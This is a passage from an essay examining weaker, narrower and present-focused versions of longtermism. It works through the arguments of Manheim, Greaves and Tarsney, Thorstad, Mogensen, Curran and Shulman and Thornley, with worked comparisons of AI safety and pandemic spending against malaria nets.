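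The same money spent on malaria nets, at $3,500 a life, would save about three lives. Masrani objects that researchers measured the figure for nets, while the 0.001 is an assumption, and that putting both into the same formula makes them look equally solid. By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill still held their conclusion, but they called the cost-effectiveness figures one of the weakest points in their case and conceded that the numbers needed work.

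Masrani also made a more ambitious argument, which fails. He said that the expected value of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures: one in which somebody shouts "one", another in which somebody shouts "two", and so on. But somebody could shout any of those numbers tomorrow, so by the same argument the expected benefit of a malaria net would be undefined too, and Masrani relies on calculating that benefit.

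### Manheim's proposal

David Manheim (2021), in *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, rejected both strong longtermism and ordinary economic discounting. He thought the strong view could justify almost any atrocity for a minuscule reduction in long-term risk, while ordinary discounting implies that a candy bar today is worth more than everything that will happen to humanity after the next 10,000 years. He proposed valuing the near term and the long term about equally. He admitted that he had no rigorous basis for an even split, but said that almost any serious weight on the far future would be a large change from current practice.

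In the discussion that followed, Manheim made clear that he meant the future as a whole should get no more than half the weight. He didn't mean counting each future life as half a life, which would still let the future dominate every decision, since half of a quadrillion is enormous.

Extinction would kill everyone alive and also destroy the whole future. Manheim gives these two losses equal weight, so cutting the risk of extinction is worth exactly twice what it would be if we counted only people alive now, however long the future might be. On the cautious figures in the 2021 paper, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion of us, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, which Manheim's weighting doubles to the equivalent of 160,000. The same money spent on bed nets, at $4,000 a life, saves 250,000.

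So nets would be the better choice. But that assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the figure for AI safety rises fiftyfold to eight million, which makes nets much the worse choice. A donor who adopts these weights has to care a lot about how likely the disaster is and hardly at all about how many centuries we would lose. Manheim saw this as an advantage. He said that on the strong view there is a clear case for any measure that reduces the risk at all, whereas with a split we can ask whether the measure is worth its cost in the near term.

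Manheim's post named Toby Ord and MacAskill as typical of the strong camp, and both objected. Ord replied, "I don't think I'm a proponent of strong longtermism at all", at least as the earlier draft of the paper defined it. He compared being a longtermist to being an environmentalist, for whom the environment is a core concern but not the only one. MacAskill said that his next book would defend only the weaker view. Manheim then corrected the post.

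MacAskill also said that in philosophy articles, writers argue forcefully for a position and don't report everything they believe. He added that he and Greaves had written the paper for academics and hadn't expected so many other readers. He said Greaves "really doesn't know whether she buys strong longtermism", because her view depends heavily on how much a given amount of money can reduce the risk of extinction. He had suggested changing phrases such as "defend strong longtermism" to "explore the case for strong longtermism".

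The 2021 text, two months old at that point, says "We will defend both axiological and deontic versions of this thesis". That wording fits poorly with calling the text an exploration, though philosophers plausibly do argue for claims they are unsure of. In the same year, Greaves and colleagues also made the case for the strong claim in a chapter of *The Long View*, a book about policy and philanthropy whose readers are not mainly academic philosophers.

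MacAskill's suggested change would affect how firmly the paper asserts its thesis, but not the thesis itself. In the 2023 version, which Greaves and Tarsney quote, impact on the far future is still "the most important feature of our actions today". The paper came out in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025 under its original title. In the book's summary, Greaves and colleagues define longtermism as the view that the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". The book therefore contains both the weak definition and a chapter arguing for the strong claim.

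### Splitting the weights or splitting the money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, replied to Manheim that atrocities are not a special problem for longtermists. He argued that we have a taboo on committing them for a brighter tomorrow because that tomorrow almost never arrives, whether it is two years away or a million. Another commenter answered that there is a limit to the harm an ordinary goal could seem to justify. Nobody could think that better school lunches for a few thousand children would justify torturing hundreds of thousands of people, but a payoff of astronomical size has no such obvious limit.

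Yudkowsky also objected to the even split. He thought it "wildly unlikely" that an impartial calculation would find the present worth about half as much as the whole future, or a quarter, or three-quarters, because if the future counts at all in such a calculation, it will count for vastly more. Manheim's conclusion looked to him like a truce between the part of a person that cares about galaxies and the part that cares about ice cream. He was happy for people to devote a quarter or half of themselves to the long term, but he wanted them to stop presenting that choice as a calculation.

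Splitting your resources equally between two values is different from giving the two values equal weight, as a commenter showed with an example from a talk by Ord. To put the example in simple numbers, suppose you have 100 units of money and three projects. Each unit spent on A produces 10 units of long-term value and no near-term value. Each unit spent on B produces 7 of both. Each unit spent on C produces 10 units of near-term value and no long-term value.

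If you weight the two kinds of value equally, A scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and so does C, while B scores ½ × 7 + ½ × 7 = 7, so all the money should go to B. If you instead give half your money to the best long-term project and half to the best near-term one, you fund A and C, and B gets nothing.

| How you spend 100 units | Long-term value | Near-term value |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 700 | 700 |
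| Half on A, half on C | 500 | 500 |

Dividing the money gives you less of both because B is fairly good. If B produced only 4 of each kind per unit, dividing the budget would give you more, 500 of each instead of 400. But effective altruists who keep one fund for the far future and another for the present could easily miss projects like B, since neither fund would rank them first. Another commenter expected a movement that took the middle view seriously to put more effort into better institutions, economic development and reforms to how science is done.

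### Whether the weak claim leads back to the strong one

Someone who accepts all three premises of the case for longtermism may wonder why the far future is only one priority among several. MacAskill came close to this problem in a 2019 comment under his own post, where he wrote that adding four assumptions to the mild view leads to the strong or very strong one. Two are factual claims that the future is big and that we can affect it. The others are expected utility theory and agent-neutral consequentialism, which tells everyone to bring about the best outcome regardless of whom it benefits. The case for the weak claim already includes the factual assumptions, so someone who wants to hold only that claim has to reject one of the other two or find a better reason for not accepting the stronger view.

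Modest doubts about the facts might be enough, but Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for the far future span so many orders of magnitude that the true figure is unlikely to be close to the one for nets. Their figure for pandemic preparedness is close on their smallest estimate of the future's size, but a weak longtermist would also need to reject their figure for AI safety.

Another way to stop is to appeal to moral uncertainty, but whether this works depends on how you handle the uncertainty. Ord and MacAskill have defended a method that averages the values different moral theories assign to an option, weighted by your confidence in each theory. Suppose you are 10 per cent confident in a theory that values a grant for AI safety at a million lives, and 90 per cent confident in one that values it at nothing, while both value a grant for nets at 250 lives. The AI grant scores 100,000 and the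 nets 250, so the choice depends on a theory you have little confidence in. Several people in the discussion of Manheim's post noticed this. One had yet to see a compelling argument that we should hedge because of moral uncertainty, and so wanted "a less contentious version that we would be willing to stand behind in public".

Another way to handle uncertainty is a moral parliament, an idea of Bostrom's that Ord and Toby Newberry have developed. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to your confidence in it, and the delegates bargain. A theory doesn't get more delegates for implying that more is at stake, so theories that put the future first get only their share. Worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several moral outlooks, has a similar effect, though somebody still has to choose the shares and watch for projects like B. Either method stops the weak view from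 becoming the strong one, but only for people who refuse to simply choose the option with the highest expected value.

The remaining possibility is that we are allowed to favour the near term. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* argues that the axiological claim (about what is best) does not entail the deontic one (about what we ought to do), because morality may let us give our own lives and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. MacAskill suggested in 2019 that this permission might also cover spending on present-day projects.

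The 2021 paper gives this permission much less room. As Thornley explains in *Summary*, the paper allows only larger personal sacrifices or serious moral rules to excuse us from taking a far better option. A permission to favour your own life helps to explain why you can keep most of your salary. It does less to explain why $1,000 you have already decided to give away should go to nets rather than pandemic defence, because you give up the money either way. To defend choosing nets, you would need a stronger duty to people already alive, or a theory on which tiny benefits to vast numbers don't add up. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, and Curran both argue that theories which reject such adding up are a problem for the strong claim.

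In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) proves what he calls "troubling impossibility results" for critics who would reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, even if we had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people. He is discussing the axiological claim, so his results don't apply to someone who accepts that claim and claims only that we may act otherwise.

Weak longtermism is therefore a stable position for people who can say where they stop following the longtermist argument and why. MacAskill's definition doesn't require this, but the reason affects what they should fund. Manheim's weights could favour bed nets over AI safety, while someone who relies on a personal permission may have no grounds for preferring nets when the money is already set aside for charity.

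### What the weak claim asks of common sense

MacAskill wanted a claim that most people would already find attractive, and the one he chose may be too easy to agree with. He and a colleague had asked Americans with university degrees whether people in the distant future matter as much as those alive today, and he read the answers as showing "broad appeal". Another researcher warned that few people like to say that anyone matters less, and had found quite different results in a separate survey. Another commenter reported meeting many people, even at effective altruist events, who gave future generations no value.

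The 2021 definition is even easier to accept, because it puts no number on "key" or "long-term". A minister planning flood defences for 2100 can agree with it. So can an economist who discounts at 1.5 per cent a year, a rate at which a benefit 1,000 years away counts about three million times less than the same benefit today. MacAskill deliberately worded his 2019 definition to exclude such economists.

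The weak claim departs from common sense once somebody adds a timescale of thousands or millions of years, and even then people may disagree less about whether the distant future matters than about how much to spend on it. Greaves and MacAskill reported in 2021 that only one major foundation made the risks of advanced AI a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on them. A voter who calls the distant future a key priority and thinks that sum is plenty has accepted the definition without accepting what MacAskill hoped would follow from it.

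## Limiting the claim to a few decisions and modest sacrifices

Longtermists can also keep the strong claim but apply it to fewer decisions. Effects on the far future may then determine where a foundation sends its next grant, but not what you eat for breakfast or how much of your salary you keep. This reply is aimed mainly at people who fear that longtermism would take over every part of life.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

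Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case for strong longtermism proves less than many of its supporters think. Its main examples are technologies that could end human history, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Even if every step is sound, the case directly shows only that donors, people choosing careers and some policymakers should do significantly more to reduce a handful of risks. Greaves and Tarsney call this minimal longtermism and contrast it with expansive longtermism.

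| | Minimal | Expansive |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | Reducing risks from technology | A wide variety, with little in common |
| Decisions | Grants, careers, some public budgets and regulation | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Resources | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Still holds with more than 50% of world GDP |

The percentages are only illustrative. Greaves and Tarsney think the expansive view may be true, but they call the arguments for it "significantly less robust and significantly more speculative". This admission is notable because Greaves co-wrote the best-known defence of the strong claim.

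They look at several ways of improving the far future that don't directly target dangerous technology. Some would reduce the same risks indirectly. If every country's health system met the minimum international standard, doctors could catch a pandemic early wherever it began. On most estimates of the risk, this would be more cost-effective than bed nets even if we counted only its effect on extinction. They find economic growth less promising because, if living standards eventually level off, growing faster today only gets people to the plateau sooner. Campaigns to improve humanity's values or institutions have to compete with thousands of years of other people's campaigns, and their successes could be reversed, whereas extinction is permanent. The most promising exceptions are investing money for later philanthropists to spend and settling space, where each year of delay puts more galaxies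 out of reach.

If reducing technological risk were the only item on that short list, Greaves and Tarsney say, it would be "equally true and more informative" to call that the most important feature of our actions, without mentioning the far future in general. The word "longtermism" can also mislead donors because it covers hopeless projects as well as valuable ones. So anyone who holds only the minimal view has a good reason to organise around existential risk instead of longtermism.

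The standard argument also has little bearing on most decisions, because the options that would most help the far future usually aren't available. A transport minister planning bus routes can't send the money to AI research, because the rest of the government or the courts would stop the transfer. Someone choosing between cereal and toast at breakfast has no such option either.

An expansive longtermist can try to argue that longtermism applies even to choosing breakfast, because the choice has small, indirect effects on the long-run future. If a woman gives half of whatever is left in her account each month to pandemic prevention, a more expensive breakfast leaves her less to give. Even people who give nothing have some influence on economic growth, population and social norms, any of which might make the long-run future better or worse. Greaves and Tarsney call this the "many levers" argument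 and find it suggestive but inconclusive. Effects this small may well not matter if reducing existential risk does ten or a hundred times as much good as the best ordinary charity, but they could easily outweigh the pleasure of the breakfast if it does a quadrillion times as much.

Under Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future's size, AI safety work is 40 trillion times as effective as malaria nets. A longtermist who accepts that estimate therefore needs some further reason to agree with the minimal view, even though the view reassures people who want to keep the far future out of daily life.

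### Why the far future might drop out of most decisions

Thorstad offers such reasons that don't depend on rejecting longtermist values. He asks how often an option's expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of any of the options.

One of his reasons is that large, lasting effects may be too improbable to matter much. If the possible long-term effects of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty is less than one in a million, and the astronomical outcomes add practically nothing to the expected value. The effects of even huge shocks can also fade quickly. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

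Good and bad effects may also cancel out. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government or into her chief opponent, and has no idea which would be worse. Forecasts over 20 or 30 years have a mixed record, and Thorstad knows of no studies outside a few narrow scientific fields that test forecasts over centuries.

Finally, people can choose only among options they know about. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on the right days, would change the course of history, but a donor with $5,000 can't find them and has to pick from half a dozen charities.

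Thorstad concedes one case to the longtermists. In the 1990s the US Congress began funding the Space Guard Survey, which has since mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Astronomers can predict orbits, and extinction certainly lasts, so his doubts hardly apply. His 2021 paper puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, on the lowest estimate of the future's size that he considers. But that figure seems to leave out the probability of an impact. With the inputs he lists, the sum is:

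10¹³ lives × 1/6,000 (chance of an impact this century) × 10⁻⁶ (chance that it causes extinction) ≈ 1,667 lives

$70 million ÷ 1,667 lives ≈ $42,000 per life

That is about ten times the cost of saving a life with nets. If there are 10¹⁸ future lives, the cost falls to 42 cents per life. So the survey clearly supports longtermism only if the future holds many more lives than his lowest estimate.

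One reply to Thorstad accepts nearly everything he says. The strong claim requires only one available option whose far-future benefits exceed every near-term benefit. Anyone deciding where to give money can give it to asteroid detection, so if that option qualifies, the claim holds for every such decision, however unpredictable the other options are. Greaves and MacAskill had limited their claim to spending and careers by 2021, whereas Thorstad deliberately challenged their broader 2019 version.

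The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't justify much of what longtermists want to fund. On Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of the future's size, asteroid detection saves only 12 times as many lives per dollar as malaria nets. Their figures for AI safety are much larger, but they have no basis comparable to the orbital mechanics behind the asteroid estimate. Even if longtermism is true of donors who could fund telescopes, it doesn't follow that they should fund AI research.

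### How much of the world's income

Some critics imagine the present generation toiling for its descendants. Greaves and Tarsney use a toy model to see how much a longtermist optimum might cost. In the model, the world divides its income between present consumption and reducing existential risk. Both have logarithmic returns, so when spending on either doubles, the next dollar spent on it does half as much good.

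Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001 per cent of its income, and that one more dollar there does ten times as much good as a dollar for somebody living on $500 a year. Spending on existential risk can rise tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, before it loses that advantage. Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would take 4 per cent of world income. At those two levels, an extra dollar does equal good in either use, and this remains true if both levels rise in proportion. The best division is therefore 4 to 0.01, or 400 to 1, which gives existential risk about 0.25 per cent of the total.

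If the extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good, the best division is 4 parts for people to live on and 10 parts for existential risk. Existential risk then gets 71 per cent, which leaves each person about $3,570 a year. The two middle rows below apply the same formula to other starting points.

| How much more good the next dollar does on existential risk | Best share of world income |
|---|---|
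| 10 times | 0.25% |
| 80 times | 2% |
| 4,000 times | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 71% |

The third row matters because 4,000 is the factor by which AI safety beats nets on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future's size. The match is rough, since they compare AI safety with nets, while the model compares risk reduction with cash for the very poor. Still, a longtermist who accepts their AI figure and this model can't promise critics that 2 per cent would be enough, even if nobody ever settles space. To keep the sacrifice small, the longtermist would have to dispute the figure or show that returns fall faster than the model assumes.

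The model also shares consumption equally, at roughly $12,500 a person before any spending on risk. Even in the row with 0.25 per cent, most people in rich countries would therefore have to cut their consumption sharply, though nearly all of what they gave up would go to poor people alive today.

What the money buys matters too. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a bleak world in which most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism and live on rice and beans, with little healthcare and no money for the arts. In another world they imagine, cheap, targeted measures soon run out, and the best remaining protection is competent government, education and prosperity, which living people want anyway. They think the bleak world is somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel. This may not reassure a critic, since it is a reason to think the bleak world would be unstable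 rather than wrong.

### From what is best to what we ought to do

If the optimum is that extreme, perhaps nobody is obliged to pursue it. Greaves and Tarsney say that anyone who finds it too demanding should give up the rule that we must always do what is best, and need not change their estimate of what is best. But they add that it is more plausible that we should move significantly towards the optimum than that we need not move towards it at all.

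Greaves and MacAskill use the stakes-sensitivity principle to explain when we are obliged to act. It says you ought to choose one of the near-best options when a great deal of value is at stake, doing so breaks no serious moral rule, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Kant held that you may not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he paid too little attention to the stakes. Likewise, people may have to give up luxuries in wartime that they could keep in peacetime. The principle is compatible with the views that you may always save your own child and that torture is always wrong. Greaves and MacAskill believe that choices about careers and charitable giving in rich countries meet all three conditions.

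Mogensen was answering their less guarded 2019 version, but his main objection applies to both. It uses the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. If your parents had conceived a year later, their child would have been somebody else. Large policies change who meets whom and when, and therefore who will be born. If we choose a worse policy, the people who later live under it can't complain that we made them worse off, because under the better policy they wouldn't exist.

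In Mogensen's example, Hiroko wants a child but has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers well-being and agrees that waiting would be better, but he doubts that she has to wait. She may have the blind child if the only alternative is no child, and she may have no child if the only alternative is the sighted one. Anyone who says that she still may not choose the blind child over the sighted one has to explain why, and Mogensen finds no explanation that works. Hiroko's own sacrifice doesn't explain the difference between these cases, since we can suppose that she would be equally happy whatever she did.

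A longtermist could object that one child's sight matters little compared with the whole future. Mogensen therefore imagines Hiroko facing the same choice again and again. If she may take the less good option each time, she may presumably plan to take it every time, and the total loss can grow without limit while she is never obliged to choose the better option.

On Mogensen's explanation, the great value of a better far future could fail to oblige anyone because a reason can justify an act without requiring it. The chance to save a stranger at great risk to your own life justifies missing lunch with a friend, but it doesn't oblige you to give up an afternoon of video games. Perhaps the happiness of possible people works the same way. A couple could then have a child even at some cost to others, though no couple would have to, and working for a better far future would be admirable but optional.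 In the version Mogensen develops, however, the misery of possible people does create requirements, so a duty to prevent a terrible future could survive.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the objection would undermine climate policy. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who aren't born yet, and any serious policy will change which people are born. If that meant their well-being created no obligations for us, we would owe them almost no cuts in emissions, which Greaves and MacAskill call "clearly incorrect". This is a strong reply. Mogensen's view leaves room for some climate duties, owed to living people or meant to prevent lives not worth living, but these would be weaker than the duties most climate campaigners believe in.

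In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran accepts that future people can have complaints just as we can, but concludes that we usually have no duty to put them first. She argues from contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists weigh objections one person at a time, so one person's strong claim outweighs many people's tiny ones. For example, they would cure Arthur, who already has a fatal disease, rather than spend the money on a pill that would remove a 0.005 per cent risk of the disease for each of 100 million people, even though the pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation.

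Curran accepts that when the risks are independent, some contractualists could say that about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and that each of them has as strong a complaint as Arthur. But an asteroid or a rogue AI would kill everyone or nobody, so there is no such group of 5,000. Each of the 100 million people still has only a tiny complaint, because the pill would most likely make no difference to any of them.

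The same contractualist reasoning applies to a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city of ten million. By that reasoning, the government should pay for one sick man's treatment and do nothing about the volcano. Curran admits that this is "a hard bullet" to bite and tries to distinguish the volcano from the far future. Engineers and planners know how to protect people from many natural disasters, and a programme that covers enough of them will probably save somebody eventually. We doubt whether our efforts to help the far future work at all. That may be true of AI safety, but asteroid detection seems more like preparing for the volcano.

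Mogensen shares Curran's conclusion but rejects this argument for it. He thinks nobody should take seriously a view on which we should save one identified patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, however many millions of lives the vaccine would save. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about voting and about fighting in the Second World War, where one person's contribution barely helps any other individual. But they concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against such theories rather than try to accommodate them.

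Richard Yetter Chappell defends the principle against another critic, Charlotte Unruh, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. Unruh thinks the duty to help others leaves us some freedom to choose whom we help. Chappell asks you to imagine your finger resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. He argues that it would be indecent to lift your finger because you prefer to support music. If a second button would support the arts, some people will think you may press that one instead. But if the first button would stop a genocide, you clearly have to press it.

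The button example shows that stakes matter when the people in danger already exist. Mogensen could accept this and still say that Hiroko may conceive now. To extend the argument to the far future, Chappell also needs his footnoted claim that we can have reasons to create happy lives for the sake of the people who would live them, just as we have reasons not to create miserable ones. On Mogensen's view, only the reasons against creating miserable lives can oblige us. They disagree about longtermism largely because they disagree about whether this asymmetry exists.

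Chappell's fallback argument is that good people want to act well, not merely to avoid wrongdoing, so the far future may be the wisest choice for a donor even if it isn't a duty. That is easier to accept than an obligation, because someone who gives to malaria nets does nothing wrong, even though they could have done better. It partly answers critics who thought longtermism asked too much, but not those who object that it ranks the living poor second.

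### The money already set aside

Greaves and MacAskill think their argument about duty is clearest when we hold fixed how much a person gives away. Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year and gives 10 per cent of it to charity. An argument limited to her charitable budget implies only that she should give that $6,000 where it does the most for the far future, and doesn't apply to the $54,000 she keeps. She lives in the same flat and takes the same holidays as before, so it would be odd to call this duty too demanding.

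But at $4,000 a life, her $6,000 could have bought enough nets to save one or two people a year, and those people lose out when she switches. If she instead raised her giving to 15 per cent and sent the extra $3,000 to AI safety, the loss would be hers. Fixing the budget protects donors from extreme demands by making the far future compete with the poor for the same money, so it is a weak reply to critics who were worried about the poor. In a separate article, Mogensen (2021) argues that philosophers have long assumed utilitarianism would require the rich to give to people in extreme poverty, when it seems to put the far future ahead of those people.

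Greaves and MacAskill also don't commit to limiting their claim to how a budget is spent. They admit that the case is less clear for the budget's size, and they allow that there may be a cap on how much morality can require of anyone. But they doubt that society or most people in rich countries are anywhere near it, and say we ought to be doing "a lot more for the far future".

A government has no obvious equivalent of the nurse's 10 per cent. Foreign aid comes closest. Suppose a country spends $1 trillion a year, including $10 billion on aid. If the argument covers only the aid budget, taxpayers pay no more than before. But moving all of that budget to existential risk would mean not saving 2.5 million lives a year, assuming that nets could still save lives at the same price on that scale. If the argument covers the whole trillion, it puts pensions and hospitals at risk, and the demands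 could again be extreme. Taxpayers also have to pay, unlike the nurse, who chose to give.

A government could say that it owes more to its own citizens, but such special ties may not be enough to outweigh the interests of future people. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, points out that these ties give us reason to care more about some people, but we still owe complete strangers considerable concern. The interests of a quadrillion strangers would therefore still prevail. Riedener instead looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today. One is that their lives may be so unlike ours that we can't genuinely appreciate what makes them good. On this view, we often ought to act for people alive now, such as Ukrainians under attack, even when AI safety would do more expected good. We should also do much more for the far future than we do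 now.

Floris (2026) likewise finds that someone who denies distant people equal moral status can accept moderate longtermism but not strong longtermism. A government that takes either route has given up the strong claim rather than limited it. It could also rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis for its living citizens, without considering the far future.

### Long odds and a few decision-makers

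Limiting the claim to individual donors makes the complaint about tiny probabilities harder to answer. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that $1 billion of careful spending would avert an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000 at least. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, which carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a society that spent the $1 billion would be acting on a higher probability than that. But the nurse's $6,000 gift would, in proportion, have only about a one-in-17-billion chance of averting the catastrophe.

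Greaves and MacAskill concede that odds like these may be a problem for individuals even if they aren't for society. They are inclined to trust our intuitions about society and distrust those about very small probabilities. This is awkward for defenders, because the argument is least demanding when it concerns one person's charity budget, but the odds look most reasonable for a whole society's spending.

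None of these limits answers the objection that a small elite decides. Minimal longtermism is a claim about what foundations, talented people choosing careers and some officials should do. It doesn't apply to most people because they don't control the relevant money. Greaves and Tarsney contrast a moral transformation of society with a modest redirection of government and philanthropic budgets. The transformation would be far more demanding, but longtermists would have to persuade the public to accept it, whereas they could redirect a foundation's budget by persuading only its trustees.

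## Arguing from the interests of people alive today

Longtermists can also defend their work on existential risk by counting only the interests of people alive today, most of whom would pay something to avoid dying in a catastrophe. They then have to compare pandemic defence and AI safety with every other way of helping those people, including malaria nets, without counting the benefits to a quadrillion future people.

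### "You and everyone you know"

Neel Nanda made the case in February 2022 in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (EA is short for effective altruism). He had recently joined Anthropic and worked full-time on AI safety, but he was sceptical of total utilitarianism and didn't really think of himself as a longtermist. He argued that newcomers need to believe only that either AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in their lifetime or biological threats have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He called moral philosophy in introductory material "an unnecessary distraction", because every extra claim is another point at which a listener may give up.

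Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander argued more bluntly in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that if you are under about 50, AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought it perverse to begin with your duties to descendants in the year 30,000. That opening asks people to accept a controversial philosophy and invites the charge that longtermists are cold towards people who are suffering today. He did think the philosophy could occasionally change what you fund. A longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01 per cent a year, since the gain compounds over centuries, or to shift a civilisation's values slowly. But he rarely saw longtermists fund either kind of work except for its shorter-term effects.

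The journalist Matthew Yglesias saw the dispute as one about facts. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), he imagined a charity worker who is studying bed nets and discovers a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within decades. She would need to convince people that the parasite exists, but she wouldn't need to convert them to effective altruism. He argued that AI researchers who expect a catastrophe within 20 to 40 years are in the same position, because people disagree about their forecast, not about whether to avoid extinction.

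All three are right that a high chance of dying soon is alarming on any moral view, but a risk can be large without there being a good way to spend money on it. One of Nanda's readers pointed out that you also need a plan for lowering the 1 per cent, and that many people in AI and biosecurity think careless work makes things worse. Another reader responded to Nanda's caveat that someone could accept his probabilities and still reasonably consider poverty, climate change or factory farming a bigger problem. In that case, the reader said, longtermism might be the reason to put AI first, and so would not be a distraction. Nanda answered that most of these disagreements are about facts, and that the moral ones could wait until later in the conversation.

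MacAskill, replying to Alexander, doubted that the two approaches would go on recommending the same projects. He wanted to promote the goal he cared about and not merely a means to it. People who give up beef for their health may switch to chicken, which does nothing for the animals. Likewise, people who join the cause because they fear for their own lives may leave if the danger recedes. Or they may decide that the risk is small beside what AI could do for them, and want it built faster. (Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch advanced AI, which also starts from the interests of living people, shows that this worry is a serious one.)

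### What a government would pay for

The fullest version of the argument from the interests of people alive today is Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, and it became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They judge catastrophe prevention by the test that US agencies already use for car safety and pollution rules.

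They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years they borrow Toby Ord's estimates: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17% per century

1 − 0.83^(1/10) ≈ 1.85% per decade

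A catastrophe of this kind would kill at least five billion of the fewer than nine billion people alive. That gives an average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during the next decade, which they estimate is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Next they price a programme to reduce the risk.

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Federal pandemic defences, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment | $176.4 billion |
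| Monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round the total up to $400 billion and assume this spending would lower the chance of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

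To put a price on that, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each give $700 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million and its main one is $11.8 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest. They also assume that the government pays all the costs now and gets all the benefit in ten years' time, discounted at 7 per cent a year:

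0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million Americans ≈ 181,500 lives (after some rounding down)

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The programme is therefore worth about 1.6 times its cost. Some of the Americans it would save in 2035 aren't born yet, but about 80 per cent of the years of life gained would go to people alive in 2025. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which still exceeds the $400 billion cost.

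These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the size of the risk reduction. To defend it, they ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and say it seems plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, while 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. No trial or past programme shows which figure is closer to the truth.

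Two parts of the programme depend on this guess much less than the whole does. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the table cost about $30 billion a year. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, the measures would need to prevent about one in five to be worth their cost, and we can work this out without estimating the chance of extinction.

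The AI work passes easily because it costs so little. At the rates above, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000, so a sceptic could think AI safety research is very unlikely to work and still approve that budget.

### Why Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost each American about $120 a year. A government that regarded the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would have no reason to stop there. Shulman and Thornley imagine it paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and building underground colonies whose permanent residents train to restart civilisation. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. They say the argument from future generations "overshoots"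 because it supports the modest programme but also sacrifices that voters would never accept.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much less spending, because a measure passes only if it costs no more than people would pay for their own safety. It justifies almost no spending on refuges, which are shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild after a disaster, because a refuge might prevent extinction but would save hardly anyone alive today.

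To make room for refuges, Shulman and Thornley add "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount that citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. US agencies already count this now and then. When the Justice Department assessed rules on access for wheelchair users, it considered what other people would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend:

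$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year

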